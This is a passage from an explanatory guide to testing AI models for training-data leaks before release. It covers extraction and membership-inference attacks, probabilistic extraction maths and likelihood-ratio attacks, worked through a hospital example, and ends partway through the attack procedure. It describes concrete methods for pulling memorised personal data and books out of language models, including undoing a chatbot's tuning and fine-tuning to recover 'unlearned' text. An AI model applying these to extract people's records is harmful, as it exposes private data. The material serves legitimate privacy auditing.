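# Checking AI models for leaks of their training data before release: methods, costs and ethics

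## What a trained model can leak and what to settle before testing it

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, such as text for a language model or past patients' records for a diagnostic model. Developers want it to learn general knowledge, such as how English sentences are structured or which shadows on a chest X-ray suggest pneumonia, but training also leaves traces of particular examples. A trained model may memorise a person's phone number or a page of a novel so exactly that a stranger can extract it with the right prompt. Other models never reproduce their training data but respond slightly differently to the records they learned from, and a careful tester can use that difference to work out whose records were used.

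In a leak test before release, or privacy audit, the developer looks for these problems by attacking its own model much as an outsider would and counting how often the attack works. Two competent testers can report very different leak rates for the same model if they start with different assumptions about the attacker, the records and the version of the model.

### How single examples survive training

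A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a training passage made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the training program computes a loss:

L = −log [ p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, also called weights) to reduce the loss, and repeats this across the whole dataset. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the optimal solution to this task is to memorise what follows every prefix in the training set. A model rarely needs to do this with ordinary prose, because knowing English already makes the next word fairly predictable. But knowing English doesn't help it predict the digits of a phone number, so the loss on those digits can't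 fall much unless the parameters come to encode them.

A diagnostic model behaves similarly. It returns a probability for each possible diagnosis, and training raises the probability of the correct diagnosis for every training record. So the model is often slightly more confident about those records than about new ones.

A patient's file cannot be read directly from a model's parameters. But according to the European Data Protection Board (2024), the EU body that brings together national privacy regulators, training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, which differ from the original data but may still carry its information.

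Large language models can leak training data even when they hardly overfit, that is, when they do only slightly better on their training data than on new data. For some years many people assumed these models were safe, because leaks were usually blamed on overfitting. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released to the public, had a training loss only about 10% below its loss on new text. But that figure is an average over an enormous number of passages, and the leaks come from the few that can still have an abnormally low loss.

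### Terms, and the first attacks

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own patients' data. The model takes a chest X-ray and some basic patient details and returns a probability for each of several diagnoses. The hospital would like other hospitals and researchers to use the model, and is also considering a second version that writes its findings as a short report. The definitions of basic terms below use this example.

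| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The encoding of a specific training example in a model, so that someone could recover it or a near copy | The report-writing version holds a sentence from one patient's notes |
| Extraction | Getting a model to output a memorised example | A tester prompts the model and that sentence comes out |
| Membership inference | Deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether a given record was in its training data | A tester submits a man's X-ray and concludes from the model's confidence that the hospital trained on it |
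| Member, non-member | A record that was, or was not, in the training data | An X-ray from the training set; an X-ray the hospital held back |
| Reference model (or shadow model) | A model the tester trains to learn how models behave with and without a given record | The tester trains twenty similar models, ten with the man's X-ray and ten without |
| True positive rate (TPR) | The share of members that a test correctly flags | The test flags 100 of 1,000 members: 10% |
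| False positive rate (FPR) | The share of non-members that a test wrongly flags | The test flags 1 of 1,000 non-members: 0.1% |
| AUC | The chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member; 0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect | At 0.6, the member scores higher in six pairs out of ten |

The harm in revealing membership depends on who is in the training set. If the hospital trained on everyone who ever had an X-ray there, membership reveals little about a patient. MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, a lecture on attacks of this kind, gives the example of a model trained only on patients with HIV. Anyone who can show that a person's record was in that training set learns that the person has HIV.

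Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced the attack on machine-learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained reference models on data resembling the target's, so they knew exactly which records each model had learned from. They collected these models' outputs on members and non-members and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Then they sent a record to the target model and passed its output to the classifier, which labelled the record "in" or "out". One target, built with a commercial Google service, predicted which of 100 procedures a Texas hospital patient had undergone. The test set held equal numbers of members and non-members, so a guess would be right half the time. More than 70% of the "in" labels were correct for half of the procedures, and more than 85% were correct for over twenty.

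Extraction from a large language model came four years later, when Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2. They had the model generate 600,000 pieces of text and looked for those to which it assigned a suspiciously high probability, for instance compared with the probability a smaller model assigned. They inspected 1,800 candidates by hand and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed 604 as verbatim training text. Of these, 46 named individuals, not counting people in the news, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details. Some of the text came from a single web page.

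The 604 examples were a loose minimum. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) automated the search and counted 165,628 distinct 50-token strings of training text from the same model. The earlier examples were longer, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but most of the increase must come from searching harder. A low extraction count may therefore be due more to a limited search than to the model having memorized little.

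Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that extraction and membership tests need not agree, so a developer can't simply run the cheaper one. A record can visibly shift a model's scores and still resist extraction, which is reason enough not to treat a membership score as an estimate of how much text will come out. A model can also reproduce a text word for word in response to one special prompt while every score based on its loss shows no sign of the text. This requires control of the training run, so it is mainly a worry when the tester doesn't trust the trainer.

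An attack's average accuracy can also mislead. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. A simple real attack, which flags low-loss records, reached 60% accuracy on an image classifier but was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of records it was surest about. It was mainly good at recognising non-members.

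This is why testers look at the TPR when the FPR is very low. The test in the table has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1%. If an attacker ran it on the X-rays of a million people, 10,000 of whom were in the hospital's training data, it would flag 1,000 members and 990 others, so about half the flags would be right. With the same TPR but an FPR of 5%, it would flag 49,500 others, and only about 2% of the flags would be right.

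### What makes memorisation worse

Researchers have established three main drivers of memorization in language models: the size of the model, the number of times a text appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt. The standard measurements come from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which gave models the start of a training passage and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly, a test called discoverable extraction. The paper ran this test on four GPT-Neo models of different sizes, all trained on the same public dataset, using a sample of passages that heavily over-represented repeated text.

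A tenfold increase in the size of GPT-Neo models raised the share of training passages they completed by 19 percentage points. Most of these completions came from memorisation rather than guessing. Given the same prompts, GPT-2 models, which had learned from different data, completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

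Repetition in the training data is the cause of leaks that a developer can do most about. In the GPT-2 attack, one web page listed the same links many times, and the largest model could reproduce every link that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none of them in the same test. Deleting exact copies helps but doesn't prevent all memorization. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that models also memorize text by combining passages that only partly overlap. This is a particular problem for hospitals, because doctors routinely copy text from a patient's last note into the next one.

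The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages when given the 50 tokens before them and 65% when given 450. Some memorised text appears only when the tester supplies much of the text before it. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a proper audit probably has to prompt the model with its training data. The developer has that data but most attackers don't, so such an audit tends to find more than an attacker would.

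Predictive models leak more when they overfit and when they have more possible answers. When Shokri and colleagues attacked models that sorted shoppers into types, their guesses that a record was in the training data were correct 50.5% of the time with two types and 93.5% with a hundred. A hospital model that distinguishes many diagnoses gives an attacker more information than one that only detects pneumonia.

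### Five choices that fix the question

Nobody can say whether a model leaks until they have specified who is attacking, what the attacker has, and what would count as success. Security engineers call this specification a threat model. MIT's lecture gives an example for a hospital that offers a risk-prediction model for download. The attacker has the full model, similar data from other institutions, and a rough idea of details such as patients' ages, but does not have files stolen from the hospital or versions of the model saved during training. Listing what the attacker lacks is as useful as listing what the attacker has, because it shows which failures the test cannot detect.

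**What the attacker can see.** The hospital could put its model behind a web page that returns only a diagnosis, return the probabilities as well (such as a 78% chance of pneumonia), or let people download the weights. The classic membership attack uses the probabilities, so a test that uses only the final diagnosis may well find less leakage. The hospital can rely on that result for the diagnosis-only page, but can learn very little from it about the risk of releasing the weights. With the report-writing version, the weakest attacker sees only the text, and a stronger one also sees the probability the model assigned to each word.

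**What the attacker already knows.** This can matter even more. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained an existing language model further on 378,035 notes from family doctors, then had it write notes about particular patients, varying the patient details in the prompt. When the prompt held only public facts such as age, occupation and number of children, 4.8% of the generated text copied the patient's own records, and the notes revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When the prompt held the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic, roughly what an appointment reminder contains, 95.9% of the generated notes included a verbatim stretch of the patient's records. Where the notes touched on abortion, they separated patients who had had one from patients who had not with an AUC of 0.91,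 and the AUC for HIV was 0.82.

Some of that could be guessing from the prompt, so Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same prompts for similar patients whose notes had not been in the training data. With public facts, the two groups scored about the same. With appointment details, the average AUC over six diagnoses was 0.223 higher for the patients in the training data, and only this difference should be counted as a leak. The absolute figures are probably higher than they would be for a typical release, because nobody had removed names from the notes.

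For the X-ray model, the likely attacker is an insurer, another clinic or a relative with access to the patient's files, because membership inference normally starts from the full record, including the X-ray itself. The attacker would learn that the patient belonged to this particular training group.

A tester has to choose a **privacy unit**, which is what counts as one thing leaked. It can be a text sequence, a record, a document or a person. If the hospital tests X-rays one at a time and finds that the attack succeeds on 1% of them, it doesn't know what share of patients this exposes, because a patient with twelve X-rays is exposed if the attack succeeds on any one of them. The privacy unit also determines what a formal guarantee such as differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the trained model) would protect.

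Counting leaks by text sequence can understate or overstate how much a person is exposed. In the doctors' notes, details of a single appointment led the model to produce text from an average of 2.81 different notes, so a tester who considers each note separately will understate the patient's exposure. But 36% of the copied tokens were template text such as "Negative for chest pain", which exposes nobody.

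**The result of a leak test depends on which version of the model is tested.** A language model usually goes through several stages. The base model is trained only to continue text. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, and the finished product may add a filter that blocks certain outputs. The product is what users will see, and it will often look clean in a test even though the model may still contain memorised text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. One attack pushed a tuned chatbot back towards its earlier behaviour and extracted up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as ordinary use did. Another used a little extra training to recover personal information that had seemed to be lost. Che and colleagues say that output filters mask memorisation without removing it.

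The hospital should therefore test the version it will hand over and any version a recipient could easily turn it into. It should also check which stage of training used its patients' data. If it tuned a public image model on its own X-rays, finding no leaks in the public model doesn't show whether the tuned model leaks patient data.

**The records to test.** Testing a whole dataset is rarely possible. Carlini and colleagues estimated that running their largest model over all 800 gigabytes of its dataset would take more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they drew two samples. The first, a uniform random sample of 50,000 passages, estimates how much of the dataset a model has memorised overall. It will probably miss heavily repeated passages, which are rare and leak most, so they weighted the second sample towards those. The two samples gave very different results. The largest model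 had memorised at least 1% of its training data, but it completed between a third and two thirds of the passages in the weighted sample. Published estimates for language models in general range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), and such figures are hard to interpret without knowing the sampling method.

A hospital manager can use the uniform sample to estimate how many patients are exposed. A patient with a rare disease and a long medical record will care more about the other sample. The hospital needs both because attacks on medical models can succeed almost perfectly against some patients even when the average success rate looks no better than guessing, as Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. A tester can also add artificial records, called canaries, to the training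 data and test for them afterwards.

### Why open weights raise the stakes

In an open-weights release, anyone can download the model's parameters. For the hospital, this settles several of the five choices in the attacker's favour. The attacker can see the probabilities and the weights, and can query the model without limit or monitoring. Any filter the hospital runs on its own servers doesn't apply to the downloaded copy. The attacker can also train the model further, which could recover a patient's data that the hospital has tried to remove. Che and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had supposedly "unlearned" a text produced it again after light training on loosely related public material.

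The release is also permanent. The hospital can switch off a leaking model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies from other people's computers. If a patient later wants their data out, no one can remove it from every copy. GPT-2 reproduces some text that has since disappeared from the web pages it came from.

Attacks keep improving, and every improvement applies to models that are already out. GPT-2's weights were already public during the years when the number of texts recovered from it rose from hundreds to more than a hundred thousand. Researchers have since rebuilt certain copyrighted books almost completely from other open-weight models, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Later attacks may recover text from an open-weight model that this year's attacks miss, so a hospital testing one has reason to demand a wider safety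 margin than it would for a model it can still take down.

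## Testing whether the model reproduces its training text

The most direct leak test for a language model is discoverable extraction, in which the tester gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether it writes the rest. Large developers routinely report the result when they release a model. The test is easy to run, but a tester can misread the result and overestimate or underestimate how much the model leaks.

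### The basic procedure

For the version of the hospital's model that writes reports, a tester with access to the training notes would work like this:

1. Draw a sample of passages from the notes, each 100 tokens long.
2. Split each passage into a prefix (the first 50 tokens) and a suffix (the last 50).
3. Give the model the prefix and have it generate 50 tokens. The usual setting is greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the token with the highest probability, so the same prompt always gives the same output.
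4. Compare the output with the true suffix, and count an exact match if all 50 tokens agree.
5. Count near matches separately.

An exact-match rule misses a sentence that the model reproduces with one comma out of place. Testers therefore also use edit distance, the smallest number of tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the true suffix. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) accept up to five edits in a 50-token suffix, or 10%. That rule suits a sentence about a patient's drinking but not a phone number, because five edits can change most of the digits. For names, numbers and addresses, testers should check whether the exact string appears anywhere in the output.

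### Why one greedy attempt undercounts

Chatbot users rarely get greedy output. Most products sample, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard test can miss text that a model would reproduce under sampling. In its example, Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters trained on a public dataset called the Pile, was given the start of a training passage. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of the suffix right. The correct 37th token had only the second-highest probability, so the program chose a different one and the text diverged from the original. The standard test counts this as a miss, although the program would have got all the remaining tokens right if it had chosen the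 correct one there. With sampling, the model produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, or about once in six tries.

An attacker who wants a phone number or a credit card number can tolerate five wrong answers, because there are usually other ways to check which number is real.

Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. Let p_z be the chance that the model produces the exact suffix of passage z in one try. The chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. A passage is **(n, p)-discoverably extractable** if n tries give at least a chance p of success. Solving for n gives the number of tries an attacker needs:

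n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z)

If the model has a 1% chance (p_z) of reproducing a training text on each independent try, it needs 69 tries for an even chance of reproducing it at least once (ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = 68.97, rounded up). A 95% chance takes 299 tries (ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07, rounded up).

| Chance of the suffix in one try (p_z) | Tries for even odds | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
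| 16.2% (the passage above) | 4 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

The tester can calculate p_z without making all these attempts, by running the full passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the 50 correct suffix tokens, each given everything before it. If each token has a probability of 90%, p_z is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the results agreed. The formula also works for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several steps and not strictly from left to right. For these, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* multiplies the probability each token had at the step that filled it in. The probability of a near match is harder to calculate, because the tester would have to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of near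 copies. In practice, testers settle for an estimate or a lower bound.

Repeated sampling can extract far more training text than the greedy test. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile, and sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, while an attacker who sampled often enough would extract 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%, so the greedy test missed more passages in the larger model. The greedy test can also rank models incorrectly. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of sampled tries.

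A greedy test can also overstate the risk to ordinary users, since a suffix that greedy decoding produces every time may come up only occasionally under sampling. For Pythia 2.8B, if the tester counts only passages that are almost certain to appear at least once (p = 99.9%), the extraction rate under sampling doesn't reach the greedy rate until an attacker has made more than 169 tries.

Hayes and colleagues don't recommend a particular n and p, because the right values depend on the attacker and the data. If the hospital runs the model on its own servers, it can limit how often each user queries it and set n accordingly. If it releases the weights, n depends on how many queries an attacker's computer can run. For patient records, p should be low, because even a 10% chance of revealing someone's diagnosis is too high.

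### When a match is evidence of memorisation

A match between a model's output and its training text is evidence of memorisation only if the model would have been unlikely to produce the text without training on it. For example, a good chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Nobody would call that a leak, but similar matches are easy to mistake for leaks when the cause is less obvious.

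Running the same test on text the model has never seen helps separate memorisation from ordinary predictability. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after it was collected. With suffixes of only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the unseen passages implied a false positive rate of 1.84%. Without controls, an experimenter would have counted the whole 7.54% as memorisation, although about a quarter of it could be ordinary predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but this was much stronger evidence of memorisation because the false positive rate was 0.04%. That 0.04% came from one unseen passage, whose text was probably in the training data after all.

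The controls can also set the threshold for calling a passage memorised. Suppose the hospital has 999 passages from notes it kept out of training, and accepts a false positive rate of 1%. It computes p_z for all 999 and takes the tenth-highest value as its threshold. A training passage counts as memorised only if its p_z is higher than that. An unseen passage would have at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. With only 99 controls, the hospital could not certify a false positive rate below 1%.

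This guarantee depends on the controls resembling the training passages in everything except membership in the training set. The hospital's controls should come from the same clinics and years and use the same note templates. They should also come from patients with no notes in the training set, because a held-back note may contain text that a doctor copied from the same patient's earlier note.

A memorised passage may still be practically impossible to extract. When Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with newer books by the same writers, no 50-token suffix from the newer books had a probability above 10⁻²¹. Training text above such a threshold shows memorisation, but at 10⁻²¹ an attacker making a thousand tries a second would need longer than the age of the universe to extract it. By this measure the model had memorised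 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 tries per passage could extract only 12.3% word for word. Cooper and colleagues propose keeping the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both memorised and practical to extract. That seems right for a release decision, because the hospital's patients are at risk from text someone could actually extract, although a better attack could later extract more of what the model has memorised.

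Boilerplate causes a different problem, because the model really has memorised it but may have learned it from another source. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran their test on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. They could extract only famous quotations from one such book, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had almost certainly learned these from other sources, so the matches were not evidence that it had trained on that book. In the medical notes that Ronaghi and colleagues studied, 45% of the copied stretches also appeared in other patients' records, and 4.9% appeared in those of more than 8,000 patients. A tester should therefore search the training data for every match and count how many people's records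 contain it.

Some researchers doubt that a model's ability to complete a passage shows it was trained on that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch, collected the passages they could complete, deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with another model and got 74.4%.

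Most of these completions occurred because near copies and shorter fragments remained in the data after the exact passage was deleted, or, in a few cases, because the passage was predictable, such as a sequence of numbers. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that overlapped only partly with the passages, the share fell from 40% to about 1%. They also fine-tuned a model (trained it some more) on data that shared no long stretch with a chosen text, and the model learned to complete that text anyway. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that training on a near copy is in effect training on the passage, so these experiments don't discredit extraction as evidence. The drop to 1% supports them. Liu's result still matters for the hospital, because deleting one note from the training data may achieve little if doctors have copied its contents into the next five.

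### Contact details in ordinary documents

Fifty-token passages are convenient to test, but people worry more about particular strings, such as their home phone number. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested for such strings directly, using 500 documents from the Pile's training data, 300 containing an email address and 200 containing a phone number. For each document, it gave a Pythia model the text immediately before the address or number, generated 32 samples, and checked whether any contained the exact string.

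A model may produce some addresses, such as that of a big company's support desk, after almost any prefix. Maricato therefore repeated the test for each document with a mismatched prefix from unrelated text. He counted a document as leaking only if the model produced its address or number after the true prefix but not after the mismatched one. Applying the control to each document, instead of subtracting one average from another, lets the tester identify which documents leaked.

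Pythia-6.9B leaked 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6% (95% confidence interval 13.6% to 20.1%). The rate rose with model size, from 5.6% at 410 million parameters to 8.4% at 1 billion and 12.8% at 2.8 billion. The share that the control ruled out stayed around 6%. Email addresses leaked more often than phone numbers (21.3% versus 9.5% for the largest model).

Documents whose prefix was computer code, markup or configuration leaked about three times as often as prose documents (35.8% against 12.1%). But there were only 95 of them, against 405 prose documents, so most of the leaks (49 of the 83) came from prose. A tester looking only at general text could have missed the leaks in code, markup and configuration. Maricato tested how much of an arbitrary continuation Pythia-2.8B could recover. The model did far better on code from its training data than on unseen code, but on Wikipedia text the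 difference was close to zero.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents before training, made no measurable difference when Maricato compared Pythia-2.8B with a version trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. The leak rates were 12.8% and 14.0%, respectively. Before the mismatched-prefix control, the models had reproduced the right string for 17.2% and 18.0% of the documents, a difference well within chance (p = 0.52). This is weak evidence against deduplication, because a test with 500 documents could not have detected an improvement of a few percentage points. The deduplicated dataset was also about a third smaller, but training ran for the same number of tokens, so that model went through its data about one and a half times, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. The result does show that a developer can't skip the test on the assumption that deduplication has protected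 people's contact details.

The 16.6% applies only to documents that Maricato chose because they contained contact details, and to an attacker who already has the text just before those details. The control also doesn't fully separate memorisation from guessing. If the true prefix gives a person's name and employer, the model may be able to guess an address of the form firstname.surname@company, and a mismatched prefix removes those clues along with anything that might trigger the memorised text. Running the same test on documents the model hasn't seen would show how often it guesses correctly. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, so the 9.5% is probably the safer figure.

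Anyone who can sample from a model can run this test, and Maricato has released a tool for it. The hospital could use it on its own model with patient names, phone numbers and record numbers instead of email addresses.

### How an average hides a single work

Extraction rates for whole datasets are usually low, but the book study by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues shows why it is misleading to cite them, as developers sometimes do, as evidence that memorisation is rare. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They started a new 100-token passage every 10 characters of each book, rather than sampling a few passages, and computed p_z for each one. They counted a suffix as extracted if p_z was at least 0.1%, a threshold that corresponds to an average probability of about 87% per token. A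 book's coverage was the share of its text that fell inside at least one extracted suffix.

On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. Its coverage of most of the 200 books was under 2%, and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta over its training data, it was less than 0.4%. But the model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of the first Harry Potter book was about 96%. Cooper and colleagues then gave the model that book's opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and repeatedly fed its output back in as the next prompt. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

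In a set of medical records, an average of 0.6% could likewise mean that the model has memorised about one sentence in 170 from every patient, or the complete records of 6 patients in every 1,000 and nothing from anyone else. The two cases call for different responses, and the hospital can tell them apart only if it computes coverage for each patient and looks at the highest values. It can't test every patient this thoroughly in a large dataset, but it can start with those who have the most notes or the most copied text.

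A book can also score low because the prefixes are too short. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token ones. Longer prefixes made little difference for other books, but it is worth repeating the test with long prefixes on at least some of the records that seem safe.

### Leaks that don't copy the text

A model can reveal a diagnosis without copying its training text. If a patient's notes contain "HIV positive since 2019" and the model writes that the patient "continues antiretroviral therapy, viral load undetectable", a text-matching test finds no match, but a reader can still infer the diagnosis. Ronaghi and colleagues designed their framework for medical language models to detect such leaks. They tested six diagnoses: HIV, abortion, depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder.

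For each diagnosis, the researchers selected four groups of 100 patients. Two groups were in the training data and two were not, and one group in each pair had the diagnosis. The researchers matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes, and removed obvious clues from the prompts, such as drugs for the condition. The model then generated a note about each patient. The researchers used a second language model, GPT-5, to classify whether each note disclosed the diagnosis, and checked a sample of the classifications by hand. Only the difference in disclosure rates between patients in the training data and the others counts as a leak.

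An attacker who knew a patient's name, public details and some of their medication gained almost nothing from the patient's presence in the training data. On average, the AUC was 0.024 higher for patients in the training data than for other patients. For an attacker with the details of one appointment, the average gap was about ten times as large, with gaps of 0.32 for HIV and 0.29 for abortion. When the model attributed HIV or bipolar disorder to a patient in the training data, it was always right, and for abortion it was right 98% of the time.

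Those last figures would probably be lower in real use. Nearly half of the patients in the HIV test had HIV, compared with 0.9% in the full training data. When a condition is that rare, a false-alarm rate too low to show up among 200 patients could still produce more wrong disclosures than right ones. But a wrong disclosure can also harm the patient, and an insurer or relative reading it has no easy way to tell that it is wrong.

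The hospital could easily copy this design. It needs a group of patients whose records are held back from training, a list of the facts that would be most harmful if leaked, and people to check the judge's decisions. Ronaghi and colleagues tested a model without the further training that turns it into a chatbot. That training might make the model less likely to continue a note word for word, but might also make it more likely to answer a direct question about a patient.

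### How extraction rises with repetition

Of the copied stretches that were both medically revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Repetition is therefore common even in the most sensitive text in medical records, so it matters how many repeats make a detail extractable.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with preceding text, into the fine-tuning data of four small models, some once and others up to 50 times. After training, they gave each model the preceding text and checked whether its greedy output contained the right address or number.

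| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

As the number of copies of a string increases, the extraction rate stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply. The number of copies at which the climb starts varies widely between models. Ten copies made most of the strings extractable from Llama-3.2-1B but almost none from Gemma-3-1B, a model of about the same size. VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with differential privacy, was the most resistant, although the privacy guarantee doesn't cover data added in fine-tuning.

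Each column used different strings, so the strings themselves could have caused some of the difference. To check, Noor and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 strings at each repetition level. Extraction rose from zero at one copy to 36% at five and 90% at ten, so repetition itself caused the increase.

The number of copies that makes a string extractable depends on the training settings, so the figures in the table, such as ten copies for Gemma-3-1B, can't be treated as safe limits. In the same paper, Noor and colleagues also used settings chosen to make each model perform as well as possible at its tasks. With those settings, ten copies made 93.6% of the strings extractable from Gemma-3-1B and 95.8% from VaultGemma. A single copy made 29.8% of the strings extractable from Gemma-3-1B, although this varied a lot between runs. A developer who changes the training settings after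 the leak test should therefore run the test again.

Allowing ten sampled attempts instead of one greedy attempt barely changed the results in the main experiment. For Gemma-2-2B at five copies, the rates were 46.4% and 46.9%. The large gap that Hayes and colleagues found for 50-token passages evidently doesn't always appear for short strings, where greedy decoding has fewer chances to go wrong. A larger number of attempts might also have reproduced more strings.

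### What a zero result does not show

A test that extracts no passages shows only that one method failed on one sample. If the method extracts none of 500 randomly chosen passages, its true extraction rate could still be as high as 0.6%, because at that rate a sample of 500 would contain no leaks about 5% of the time. In a dataset of a million passages, that would be 6,000 leaks. If the leaks are concentrated in a few patients' records, a random sample can easily miss all of them.

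The result of an extraction test also depends on its method. A test that uses greedy decoding is a poor guide to what an attacker could extract by sampling a thousand times, and an exact-match test doesn't detect paraphrase. Short prefixes miss text that longer ones would extract. ChatGPT reproduced very little training text in response to ordinary prompts, but researchers eventually found an unusual prompt that extracted more. Noor and colleagues recorded no extractions in 9,600 tests of models fine-tuned with differential privacy, but still warn against concluding that extraction is impossible.

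The text placed before the prefix can also change the result. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) computed the probability of the true suffix for 50,000 prefixes from web text in three conditions: with the prefix alone, after a related document and after an unrelated one. Some suffixes crossed the threshold only when another document came first, so the standard test would have missed them. However, most of the changes happened close to the threshold, a probability of about one in nine million, so the model would reproduce few of these passages in practice. The most strongly memorised passages usually stayed above the threshold in every condition. Supplying the hospital's model with medical articles from a database before it answers would therefore not reliably stop it from reproducing patients' notes.

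A zero is most informative when the tester has computed p_z instead of only looking for matches, because the result then shows how close each passage came to being reproduced. The hospital could report, for example, that none of 10,000 randomly chosen passages had more than a 0.1% chance of coming out word for word in one try when the model was given the 50 tokens before it. That would support an estimate that fewer than about 0.03% of all passages exceed that chance under the same conditions, but not a claim that the model contains no patient data.

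## Testing whether a person's record can be recognised as training data

The hospital's X-ray classifier produces no text to extract, so the standard leak test for it is membership inference. Researchers disagree about how worrying the results are. Some have found patients whom an attacker could recognise almost without error, while others argue that such attacks hardly ever threaten anyone in practice. Much of the disagreement concerns a few unusual patients, so we start with an attack that judges each record separately.

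### The likelihood-ratio attack

A model's high confidence on a record is weak evidence that it trained on that record, because some records are easier than others. Almost any competent model will be confident about a textbook case of pneumonia, whether or not it trained on that X-ray. An odd X-ray might get 70% confidence from a model that trained on it and 20% from one that didn't. A cut-off of 90% would flag the textbook case and miss the odd one, even though training made a bigger difference to the odd one.

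The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, avoids this by comparing each record only with itself. Carlini and colleagues introduced it in the same 2021 paper that argued for measuring the TPR at a low FPR. For one patient's X-ray, it works like this:

1. Draw many random training sets from data like the hospital's and train a reference model on each, so that half of the models have learned from the X-ray and half have not.
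2. Record the probability p that each reference model gives to the X-ray's correct diagnosis.
3. Convert each p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, but their logits roughly follow a bell curve.
4. Fit one bell curve to the logits from the models that trained on the X-ray, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. Fit another to the logits from the models that didn't, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
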